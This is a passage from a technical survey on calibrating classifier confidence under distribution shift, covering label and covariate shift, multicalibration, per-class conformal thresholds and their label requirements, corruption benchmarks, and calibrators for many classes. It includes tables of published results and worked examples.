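target error ≤ 2κ × (source error) + 2 × (largest error in any w_k) / (smallest nonzero w_k)

κ is the largest class weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. It is 4 in their two-class example and about 53 in the earlier pneumonia example, where a source error of 0.01 allows a target error of about 1.05, more than half the maximum of 2. The actual target error may be much smaller.

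The source error is harder to control with many classes. With ten bins and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 1,500 calibration cases per bin for three classes, and about 140,000 per bin for a thousand classes, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

Prediction sets keep their coverage under label shift without the weights if each class has its own cut-off, fitted only on calibration cases of that class. This works because label shift does not change the distribution of scores within a class. The disadvantages are that the calibration data must be split into K parts, one per class, and that the sets are often larger.

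All these corrections need every target class to appear in the source. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) imposes the same condition when it uses class weights to estimate a classifier's calibration error on the target.

A few target labels help most when label shift is a safe assumption. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) studied two-class problems and measured error as the mean squared difference between the recalibrated probability and the correct one. Their method recalibrates on plentiful source data, then uses target labels to adjust the class frequencies. It needs on the order of 1/ε target labels to bring the error below ε, while recalibrating from scratch on the target needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5. At ε = 0.001, recalibrating from scratch takes about 32 times as many target labels, if the constants are equal.

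### Choosing the wrong repair

The assumption matters because the rise to 68% positive results in the medical test could equally come from a covariate shift, in which positive results became more common but each result still means what it did before.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| People who are sick | 80% | 61% |
| Correct confidence after a positive result | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Correct confidence after a negative result | 0.50 | 0.80 |

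The source data and the unlabelled target results are the same in both columns, and overall accuracy happens to be 80% in both. But with a deferral threshold of 0.70, the model would answer for everyone under covariate shift and defer the 32% with negative results under label shift.

Without new labels, even accuracy cannot be determined in general unless we make an assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, source data and target inputs determine target accuracy only if the assumed type of shift fixes the target's p(y|x). For example, knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which, is not enough in general.

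Correcting for the wrong type of shift can be worse than making no correction. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, simulated pure label shift with 60 classes and prediction sets meant to contain the true class 90% of the time. With one uncorrected cut-off for all classes, coverage of the worst class was 88.7%. Weighting by input density, as if the shift were a covariate shift, lowered it to 79.9%. Separate cut-offs for each class, fitted on source data, gave 89.2%.

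### Calibrating over many subgroups in advance

Another approach prepares for covariate shift before the target is known. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups at once. Let f(X) be the confidence and let Y be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the form that Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, use, the condition is

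E[ (Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X) ] = 0 for every function h in a chosen family

A function h that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside tests calibration in that group. Other functions test calibration on weighted mixtures of groups. If the family includes the importance weight w(x), the condition requires calibration on the weighted source data, which under covariate shift is the same as calibration on the target.

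In the two-group example, a confidence of 0.7 for everyone is not multicalibrated, because group A's accuracy is 0.9. A multicalibrated predictor has to assign 0.9 to group A and 0.5 to group B, and it stays calibrated for any mix of the two groups. It also ranks group A above group B, so a threshold of 0.65 defers only group B.

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested a weaker version that drops the condition on f(X) and requires only that errors average to zero under each h. They used data on 20,050 adults in one US health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second.

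| Method | Error in estimated mortality (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Use the source rate unchanged | 10.10 |
| Importance weighting | 2.37 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1.11 |
| Random forest, multicalibrated on source data | 0.52 |
| Random forest trained on weighted source data | 0.35 |

Multicalibration halved the forest's error without fitting anything to target data. But most of the improvement came from predicting mortality from age, health and other variables in the first place. The multicalibrated forest was also less reliable in some subgroups, such as people aged 18 to 24, whose mortality was 2.2%. Its estimate for them was off by 1.8 percentage points, while importance weighting was almost exact. The test concerns average mortality, so it doesn't show whether individual probabilities were calibrated.

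The family of functions also has to suit the shift. Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of increasing strength in data on who voted in the 2014 US midterm elections. A version of their method that used decision trees to search for miscalibrated groups had low error when a decision tree had generated the shift, but considerable error when a logistic model had. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, similarly conclude from theory that the benefit depends on how well the learned functions can represent the density ratio. They also find that pushing multicalibration too far can worsen predictions, so the stopping point matters.

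Wu and colleagues extend the idea beyond covariate shift by letting h depend on the label as well as the input. If a predictor satisfies the condition for every relevant density ratio, adjusting its outputs can barely improve it on any of the corresponding target distributions. But such a predictor may not exist. For example, if h(x, y) = y is included, the predictor must match every outcome exactly, which is impossible when outcomes are partly random.

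### Two targets that look the same without labels

Han and colleagues study the case where nothing links source and target. Their classifier gives each input x and class c a score s(x, c), such as 1 minus the predicted probability of c, where lower means a better match. The prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below that class's threshold q_c. For each class separately, the set should contain the true class in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. The smallest threshold that achieves this for class c is the (1 − α) quantile of s(x, c) among target cases that belong to c.

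Their impossibility proof uses two targets with identical inputs but different labels. For example, suppose a wildlife camera takes 90% of its pictures by day and 10% at night, and let α = 0.1. Every night picture has a worse score for "fox" than the threshold needed for daytime foxes. In both targets, one in nine daytime pictures shows a fox. No night picture shows a fox in the first target, while every night picture does in the second.

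The first target needs only the daytime threshold for foxes, while the second needs a higher one because half its foxes appear at night. The unlabelled pictures are the same in both, so any method without target labels must produce the same sets for both. To include "fox" for 90% of the foxes in the second target, the method has to list "fox" on at least 80% of night pictures, even if it never misses a daytime fox. In the first target, all of those night listings are useless and add 0.08 classes to the average set.

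In general the extra average set size is at least

β = m(θ − α)/θ

where m is the share of inputs in the disputed region (the night pictures) and θ is the share of class c that lies there in the second target. Here m = 0.1 and θ = 0.5. The proof requires θ to exceed α, and it also covers methods that randomise.

This increase is always less than one class per input, because the proof moves only one class. Applying the same argument to each class in turn gives a much larger increase. Suppose 345 classes are equally common among 90% of inputs, and the remaining 10% all belong to a single class, which could be any of the 345. A method that is valid in every such case has to list about 310 classes on average for that 10%.

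### How many labels an audit needs

Labelled target data remove the ambiguity. Han and colleagues propose an audit that collects m_c labelled target examples of each class c, sorts their true-class scores, and uses one of the highest as the threshold for that class. The audit chooses these scores so that all K thresholds are valid at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If a class has too few examples, its threshold is infinite and it appears in every set, which preserves coverage but means the sets can never rule that class out.

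The minimum for a finite threshold follows from a short calculation. The highest of m_c scores is too low only if all of them fall below the correct threshold, which has probability (1 − α)^m_c for continuous scores. The audit allows each class a failure probability of δ/(2K), so it needs

m_c ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α)

rounded up. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Classes (K) | Labels per class | Labels in total |
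|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 138 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

The number per class grows slowly, so most of the increase comes from having more classes to check.

An accurate threshold takes many more labels. Let ε be the largest acceptable distance between any class's estimated threshold and its smallest valid one. At a fixed confidence level, Han and colleagues prove that the total number of labels is of order

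K ε⁻² log K

Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. The upper bound assumes that scores are not too sparse near the correct threshold. The lower bound uses pairs of classes whose score distributions may have been swapped. Detecting a swap takes on the order of 1/ε² labels per pair, and the factor log K arises because the decisions for all pairs have to be right at once.

The same order applies if the tolerance is excess coverage instead of distance between thresholds. To keep every class between 90% and 95% coverage with 95% confidence, their simplest bound requires about 3,800 labels per class with three classes. With a thousand classes, it requires about 8,500 per class, or 8.5 million in total. An exact binomial calculation gives lower numbers, but the simple bound shows how many more labels a precise audit needs than the minimum one.

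These totals also apply only if the auditor can request examples by class. If labels arrive at their natural frequencies, rare classes determine how many labels are needed. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. After 31,395 labels, 59% of the classes on average still had infinite thresholds. A 90% chance that all thresholds were finite required enough labels to include about 137 examples of the rarest class on average, or roughly 184,000 labels in total, almost six times the total in the table.

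Other simulations supported the theory. In each of 180 pairs of targets that differed only in their labels, the label-free method gave the same output for both targets. The number of labels needed for accurate thresholds followed the predicted formula only loosely. It was between 0.84 and 2.22 times the predicted scale, slightly outside the factor-of-two range that Han and colleagues had set in advance.

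### What happened on real shifts

Han and colleagues then compared one shared threshold with separate class thresholds, both fitted only on source data, with a coverage target of 90%. NTU-60 contains recordings of 60 human actions, which the classifier receives as moving skeletons. N-UCLA is a similar collection recorded with a different sensor. The image tests use CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text labels. Each table cell gives the result for the shared threshold, then for separate ones. "Weakest tenth" is the average coverage over the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

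| Shift | K | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| NTU-60, new camera angles | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 82.6% → 89.7% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| NTU to N-UCLA | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
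| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

High overall coverage can hide severe failures in individual classes. On Office-Home, the shared threshold gave 98.1% coverage overall but only 19.2% in the worst class. Separate thresholds largely fixed this. On DomainNet, they improved coverage in the worst class but lowered it across the weakest tenth of classes as a whole, and they nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets. They barely helped on N-UCLA, which has only five classes, so failure does not require many classes.

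In the new-people test on NTU-60, a large, slightly outdated calibration set worked better than a small, current one. In a separate run with one fixed source split, separate source thresholds fitted on about 334 examples per class gave the weakest tenth 79.3% coverage with an average of 4.6 classes per set. Ordinary class thresholds fitted on 19 target labels per class gave 75.7% coverage with 7.0 classes per set. They overtook the source thresholds only at about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total.

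The audit with a guarantee needed even more labels. All its thresholds were finite from 74 labels per class, as the formula predicts, but its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds at 79 labels and still 2.3 times as large at 149.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The impossibility result applies to unrestricted joint shift, so label-free repairs may still be possible when covariate shift, label shift or some other restriction holds. The real-shift tests show that source thresholds can fail, but not what kind of shift caused each failure. The lower bound on labels assumes that the auditor fixes the number of labels per class in advance, so a method that chooses which classes to label as it goes might need fewer.

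The result also concerns a separate threshold for each class's prediction sets, not one overall confidence. Overall accuracy also cannot be determined without labels or assumptions, but the number of labels needed to estimate it does not grow with K. About 385 randomly chosen, labeled target cases are enough to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The same number of labeled cases, chosen randomly from those the model answered, gives the error rate above a deferral threshold to the same precision.

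## Calibration experiments with controlled shifts

Researchers can get around the shortage of target labels by creating the shift themselves. A blurred photograph of a robin still shows a robin, so they can keep the original label and measure accuracy and calibration at any degree of blur. They usually take a trained classifier and fit a calibrator using only clean images. They then distort the test images by increasing amounts and plot ECE against severity, without changing the classifier or the calibrator. Most of this work uses ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels, or CIFAR datasets corrupted in similar ways.

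The same photographs appear at every corruption level, so the class frequencies and the number of classes stay fixed, and any change in ECE must come from the corruption. The plot therefore shows how ECE changes as corruption increases. Importance weighting can't correct this kind of shift, because a clean calibration set has no heavily blurred photographs to upweight.

The design keeps the number of classes, K, fixed along each curve, so it cannot show what effect K has. The artificial corruptions may also differ from the shifts that occur in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that findings on synthetic shifts do not always hold on realistic ones, and note that most studies of calibration under shift had tested only synthetic shifts.

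### The early view

In the influential paper *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then tested each on 16 kinds of corruption at five levels, which gave 80 shifted test sets per network. They also studied the task of predicting whether users click on online advertisements, using data on 37 million of them, and created shift by replacing categorical features with random values at increasing rates.

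They compared temperature scaling with methods that average many predictions. An ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting points. Dropout runs a single network many times, switching off random units each time, and averages the results. The table gives quartiles of ECE over the shifted test sets.

| Data | Quartile of ECE | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
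|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 5.7% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Lower | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Upper | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Ad clicks | Lower | 4.1% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Ad clicks | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
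| Ad clicks | Upper | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

On both image datasets, temperature scaling did better than no correction at every quartile, but its advantage shrank as the calibration errors grew. On ImageNet, its ECE was 46% below the uncorrected ECE at the lower quartile and only 21% below at the upper one. Ensembles did much better on the hardest image shifts. To test whether this was only because ten networks have more parameters than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but the wider network was no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

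For these image models, temperature scaling did not keep the models well calibrated under shift, but it was still better than no scaling. On the advertising data, it was worse than no scaling at every quartile. A fitted temperature below 1 would produce that pattern, because it raises confidence and the shift then makes the added confidence unjustified. For the advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues also split the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, into a part for calibration and a part for how well the predictions distinguish cases. Most of the deterioration was in calibration.

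The methods ranked differently on the smallest task than on the larger ones. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight in the network, performed best under strong shift on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. However, it was the least accurate on clean digits, and the researchers found it hard to make work at all on ImageNet-sized problems.

The table can't show whether a larger K raises or lowers ECE. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet a thousand, and the median uncorrected ECE was lower on ImageNet, but the two networks also differ in depth and training, and the photographs differ in size and content.

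### Newer networks behave differently

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) was the first large revision of the earlier findings. It compared many families of image classifiers on clean and corrupted ImageNet, before and after temperature scaling. The most recent models were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions (filters that slide over an image to detect local patterns). The recent models' calibration also worsened less under shift than that of earlier models. Model size and amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, and the paper suggested that architecture was a major cause.

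One of their models, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images, whereas models are usually overconfident. They connected this with label smoothing, a training technique that moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others. With 10% smoothing and a thousand classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001, so a network that reproduced its targets perfectly would report a confidence of about 0.90 on images it always got right.

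Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that underconfidence had become common in newer models and that this changes the effect of calibration under shift. They tested one model from each of six families, three older (ResNet, ViT and Swin) and three newer (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). They used a tenth of the ImageNet validation images to fit the calibrators, then tested on the rest and on 95 corrupted versions (19 kinds of corruption at five levels each).

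On clean images, the newer models were underconfident and had higher ECE than the older models, even though they were more accurate. Temperature scaling easily corrected this, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

As the corruption increased, the uncorrected ECE rose in the older models and fell in the newer ones, although both groups became less accurate. Calibration fitted on clean images then began to raise ECE in some of the newer models. For EVA, temperature scaling left ECE 1.8 percentage points above the uncorrected level at severity 4 and 3.4 points above it at severity 5.

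Hekler and colleagues also tried three more flexible calibrators, including isotonic regression. These did better than temperature scaling on clean ImageNet, but the gap narrowed as severity increased, and for ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling outperformed isotonic regression. A flexible calibrator can fit finer details of the clean data, but those details are of little use once the images change.

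### Two sets of real photographs

Hekler and colleagues repeated the test on undistorted photographs from ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer images collected by the same procedure as the original dataset. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 again had opposite effects on the two generations of models, raising the ECE of the uncorrected older models and lowering that of the newer ones.

ImageNet-A is a much harsher test, with 7,500 natural photographs that its makers chose because a 50-layer ResNet misclassified them. The effect of post-hoc calibration depended on the model:

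- **ResNet and ViT** improved on both datasets, and by more on ImageNet-V2.
- **EVA** got worse even on ImageNet-V2, the milder shift.
- **Among the other newer models**, calibration still cut ECE substantially on ImageNet-V2 but raised it above the uncorrected level on ImageNet-A.
- **Swin** hardly responded to calibration on any of the data, clean or shifted.

The ResNet result on ImageNet-A is less informative than it looks. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet with the same 50-layer design as Hekler and colleagues' model misclassified, so their model was bound to be wrong on most of them. When a model is nearly always wrong, its ECE is close to its average confidence, and anything that lowers confidence will also lower ECE.

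The agreement between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 is better evidence, because it means artificial noise and blur aren't the only cause of the difference between model generations. But the evidence comes from only three models in each generation, and all six classify images into the same thousand classes.

### Why sharpening backfires

A shift usually lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence. As the shift grows, a model that starts out overconfident becomes more so, while one that starts out underconfident first becomes better calibrated and then overconfident.

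The constructed example below follows one newer and one older model. Both have a thousand classes and give every image one high logit and 999 equal lower ones. Each model's confidence is therefore the same for all images at a given severity, and its ECE is the difference between that confidence and its accuracy. The fitted temperature is 0.93 for the newer model, which sharpens its probabilities, and 1.08 for the older one, which softens them.

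| Model | Images | Accuracy | Confidence: raw | Confidence: scaled | ECE: raw | ECE: scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | Clean | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Newer | Moderate shift | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Newer | Severe shift | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Older | Clean | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Older | Moderate shift | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
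| Older | Severe shift | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The newer model's raw ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.05 as the images get worse, because its confidence was too low on clean images and the loss of accuracy narrowed the gap. Its confidence estimates did not improve. Both shifted rows have a raw ECE of 0.05, although the model is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other.

Scaling raises its confidence by 0.09 on clean images, where the increase is needed to match accuracy. The increase is 0.11 under the moderate shift and 0.12 under the severe one, where accuracy is too low to justify it.

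Harm begins before the uncorrected model becomes overconfident. Let g be raw confidence minus accuracy, and let d be the amount that scaling adds to confidence. In this example ECE is |g| without scaling and |g + d| with it. If d is positive, scaling makes ECE worse whenever

g > −d/2

Scaling does harm once the model's remaining underconfidence is less than half of the confidence that scaling adds. Under the moderate shift, the newer model is still underconfident by 0.05, but scaling adds 0.11 and overshoots by 0.06. This may be why scaling already hurt EVA on ImageNet-V2. For the older model, d is negative, so scaling lowers confidence and helps as long as the model's overconfidence is more than half of what scaling removes. A shift that increases overconfidence makes this condition easier to meet.

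After scaling, both models have the same ECE under the severe shift. Scaling raised the newer model's ECE and lowered the older model's, but the newer model's raw ECE was low because two errors had cancelled. This fits what Hekler and colleagues found with real models, where the newer ones had lower ECE after calibration than the older ones, even under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, despite its poor raw calibration on clean images.

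The damage matters for deferral because it moves cases across a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, the newer model in the example would defer every image under the severe shift before scaling. After scaling, it would answer every image and get 55% of them wrong.

An operator can see this risk in advance from a fitted temperature below 1, but can't tell from it how far accuracy will fall. A single temperature also sharpens the prediction for a badly blurred image just as it does for a clean one. Some proposed remedies, such as the one in *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026), instead weaken the model's prediction as the input becomes less like the training data.

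### Where the underconfidence comes from

Architecture is one possible explanation, as Minderer and colleagues suggested, but a further experiment by Hekler and colleagues counts against it as the main cause. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet on four kinds of medical image. They then applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels to one of these datasets, a set of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs in seven classes. ECE rose along with classification error in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, which had not followed this usual pattern on ImageNet.

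Hekler and colleagues attribute the unusual behaviour to training, particularly to pretraining on very large amounts of similar data. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation either, because their ViT was also pretrained at large scale, on the extended version of ImageNet, yet they group it with the older models. Label smoothing and heavy data augmentation are also plausible causes. Separating these causes would mean training many large models that differ in one respect at a time, which they did not attempt.

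The medical results also show that the effect of calibrating on clean data depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident after its final training. The same architecture can end up either way, so a model's name isn't enough to predict whether calibration will help or hurt.

### Graded tests from 2026

Two recent papers also report models whose calibration worsens under shift. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ECE rose with the severity of the corruption for every method tested. Temperature scaling still improved on the uncorrected network in many cases, but it deteriorated badly under severe corruption, especially noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found growing overconfidence in satellite-image classifiers.

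Ensembles have also kept their advantage on a newer architecture. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the ECE of a single ViT rose from 4% to 10% as the ImageNet-C corruptions became more severe, while that of an ensemble stayed at about 1 to 2%. The drawback is the same as in 2019: every network in the ensemble has to process every image.

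Sharpening can also fail outside ImageNet. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes two networks that detect two conditions on chest X-rays. Both were underconfident on data like their training data, and the four fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays from a different dataset, temperature scaling raised confidence on wrong predictions in all four cases. This was inevitable, because with two outcomes any temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction. The effect on ECE is more informative. It was small and had no consistent direction, so a correction that suited the original data no longer reliably helped.

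Corruption can also worsen a model's calibration while leaving its ability to tell classes apart largely intact. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), which tested medical image models, two models still distinguished the classes of skin-lesion images well after corruption, although their ECE rose by 11.3 and 9.4 percentage points. On chest X-rays, ECE never rose by more than 3.8 points. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, loss of calibration and loss of discrimination correlated at only 0.63, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other. Discrimination here means telling classes apart, not ranking errors below correct answers.

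## Calibration experiments from three classes to ten thousand

Corruption experiments keep K fixed, while other experiments compare datasets with very different K and leave the data unshifted. In the broadest of these, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, Le Coz and colleagues (2024) tested calibrators on text classifiers with three or ten classes and on image classifiers with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,450. The 10,450 classes come from ImageNet-21K, an extended version of ImageNet. Each result was averaged over five random splits of the labelled data into calibration and test cases, so both always came from the same distribution. The main measure was ECE, which covers only top-class calibration and so avoids the potentially exponential demands of checking full calibration.

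### Four problems with many classes

Temperature scaling and similar methods choose their parameters by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true class). This directly rewards higher confidence when a prediction is right. Le Coz and colleagues point out that when a prediction is wrong, confidence in the wrong class falls only indirectly, because cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the true class and the probabilities must sum to one.

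With many classes, lowering the temperature T may improve cross-entropy while raising confidence in a wrong prediction. Suppose a classifier gives 0.50 to a wrong class and 0.30 to the true one, and spreads the other 0.20 evenly over 998 classes. Lowering T from 1 to 0.8 shifts probability from those 998 classes to the top two. The true class rises to 0.33, which improves cross-entropy, but the wrong class rises to 0.63. If a single third class held the 0.20, the same change would lower the true class to 0.29 and make cross-entropy worse.

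The next problem is overfitting. Vector scaling gives every class its own multiplier and offset, so it has 2K parameters for K classes. Dirichlet calibration, a form of matrix scaling with a penalty on large parameters, has K(K + 1) parameters, or 109 million for ImageNet-21K.

Other calibrators were designed for two classes. Histogram binning, for example, sorts probabilities into bins and replaces each probability with the share of positive cases in its bin. The usual way to extend such a method to more classes is to fit one calibrator per class, treating that class as positive and the rest as negative. With 25,000 calibration images from ImageNet, each of the 1,000 calibrators has only 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones.

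Calibrating each class separately can also change the predicted class. If one calibrator lowers "cat" from 0.45 to 0.38 and another raises "dog" from 0.40 to 0.42, the answer changes from cat to dog. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025) found that calibrators that can change the predicted class lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, and more so with smaller calibration sets. Most of the predictions that changed were uncertain.

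### Asking whether the prediction is correct

Le Coz and colleagues replace the K separate problems with one yes-or-no question: is the prediction correct? The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the calibration set and record each predicted class and its confidence.
2. Mark each prediction as correct or incorrect.
3. Fit one two-class calibrator that predicts correctness from confidence.
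4. In use, keep the classifier's predicted class and correct only its confidence.

If the classifier is right on 80% of 25,000 images, the calibrator has 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. Histogram binning cannot change the predicted class, because the calibrator never compares classes.

For temperature scaling, the procedure changes only the loss used to choose T. The yes-or-no loss is −log(confidence) for a correct prediction and −log(1 − confidence) for an incorrect one. In the thousand-class example, lowering T to 0.8 raises this loss from 0.69 to 1.00, so the wrong prediction is no longer a reason to lower T.

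Le Coz and colleagues also state that the new loss responds more strongly to T than cross-entropy does for wrong predictions with confidence above 0.5. This is not always true, although the new loss does target the right quantity. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the third class is the true one, the slope at T = 1 is 1.40 for cross-entropy and 0.58 for the yes-or-no loss.

The table gives ECE in percent. T5 is a language model adapted to each text task. The tasks in the first three rows are judging the sentiment of reviews, the sentiment of sentences, and the logical relation between two sentences. "Yes/no" marks the new procedure.

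| Data and model | K | Calibration cases | No correction | Temperature | Temperature, yes/no | Binning per class | Binning, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, T5 | 3 | 78,741 | 5.47 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 2.87 | 0.17 |
| DynaSent, T5 | 3 | 11,160 | 8.86 | 2.19 | 2.17 | 1.90 | 1.12 |
| MNLI, T5 | 3 | 19,635 | 7.04 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.09 | 0.43 |
| Yahoo topics, T5 | 10 | 14,000 | 7.84 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 3.65 | 0.69 |
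| CIFAR-10, convolutional networks | 10 | 5,000 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 100 | 5,000 | 6.04 | 4.65 | 2.96 | 9.56 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 1,000 | 25,000 | 15.26 | 2.65 | 1.89 | 7.49 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-21K, MobileNetV3 | 10,450 | 261,250 | 12.34 | 8.69 | 4.39 | 5.50 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/16 | 10,450 | 261,250 | 6.27 | 8.92 | 6.55 | 7.89 | 0.12 |

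The new procedure improved binning in every row, usually by more when there were many classes. On the ImageNet ResNets, it cut ECE from 7.49% to 0.55%. It made little difference to temperature scaling with three or ten classes but helped with 100 or more.

For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, ordinary temperature scaling raised ECE from 6.27% to 8.92%, even though the data had not shifted. This can happen because temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy rather than ECE, and the two can conflict, as in the thousand-class example. But choosing T with the yes-or-no loss still gave an ECE of 6.55%, slightly above the uncorrected level. No single temperature seems to correct this network's calibration errors, whereas binning can correct each confidence level separately.

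Much of the gain over per-class binning comes from using one calibrator for all classes. Two earlier methods, I-Max and IRM, also fit a single calibrator, but on all K probabilities of every case. I-Max had an ECE of 0.48 to 1.07% across six families of ImageNet models, compared with 0.43 to 0.80% for binning with the yes-or-no question.

The existing implementations of I-Max and IRM ran out of memory on ImageNet-21K, though Le Coz and colleagues think this could be fixed. They would have had to process about 2.7 billion probabilities, while the yes-or-no question needs only 261,250 confidences. The smaller problem is also faster to solve. Binning for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet took 129 seconds with separate calibrators and one second with a single one.

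### What determines the remaining error

The calibration error left after yes-or-no binning is more closely related to the number of cases than to the number of classes. Among the three-class tasks, it was 0.17% with 78,741 calibration cases and 1.12% with 11,160. The second task also had a much smaller test set, which makes its measured ECE noisier.

Sampling error could account for much of the remaining ECE. On ImageNet, ten bins with the same number of images hold 2,500 each. If 80% of the predictions in a bin are correct, its estimated accuracy has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. On ImageNet-21K, each bin holds about 26,000 images and the standard error drops to 0.25 points. The measured ECE drops by a similar factor, from 0.55% to 0.17%, although there are ten times as many classes. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit the pattern as well, perhaps because classifiers rarely make mistakes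 on it.

Experiments with smaller calibration sets support the same conclusion. Le Coz and colleagues found that, for a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet, yes-or-no binning worked well with little data, while per-class binning needed a lot of it to be competitive. Ordinary temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, did not improve with more data.

ECE can mislead in these comparisons. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with a smooth function and measured an error of about 0.02 using 15 bins. With finer bins, the error was at least twice as high, because opposite errors had cancelled within the wider bins. Such cancellation matters less for a calibrator that outputs only ten different values, so the table may make temperature scaling look better than it is by comparison.

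Binning discards the differences between predictions in the same bin, and ECE doesn't measure that loss. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by Brier score, which also penalises lost information. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse than no calibration. In the multiclass tests, though, the benchmark fitted binning separately for each class. Le Coz and colleagues report that the yes-or-no version mostly improved the Brier score, but they recommend a different calibrator for ranking predictions for deferral.

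The yes-or-no question also pools all the classes, so it can hide opposite errors in different classes, as in Gupta and Ramdas's example of two diseases. Checking each class separately is hard when K is large. An ImageNet test set of 25,000 images has only 25 per class, too few to fill 15 bins. Even 1,300 images per class may not be enough. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) reports that calibration errors for individual ImageNet classes varied enormously with the number of bins, while the error over all 1.28 million images was fairly stable.

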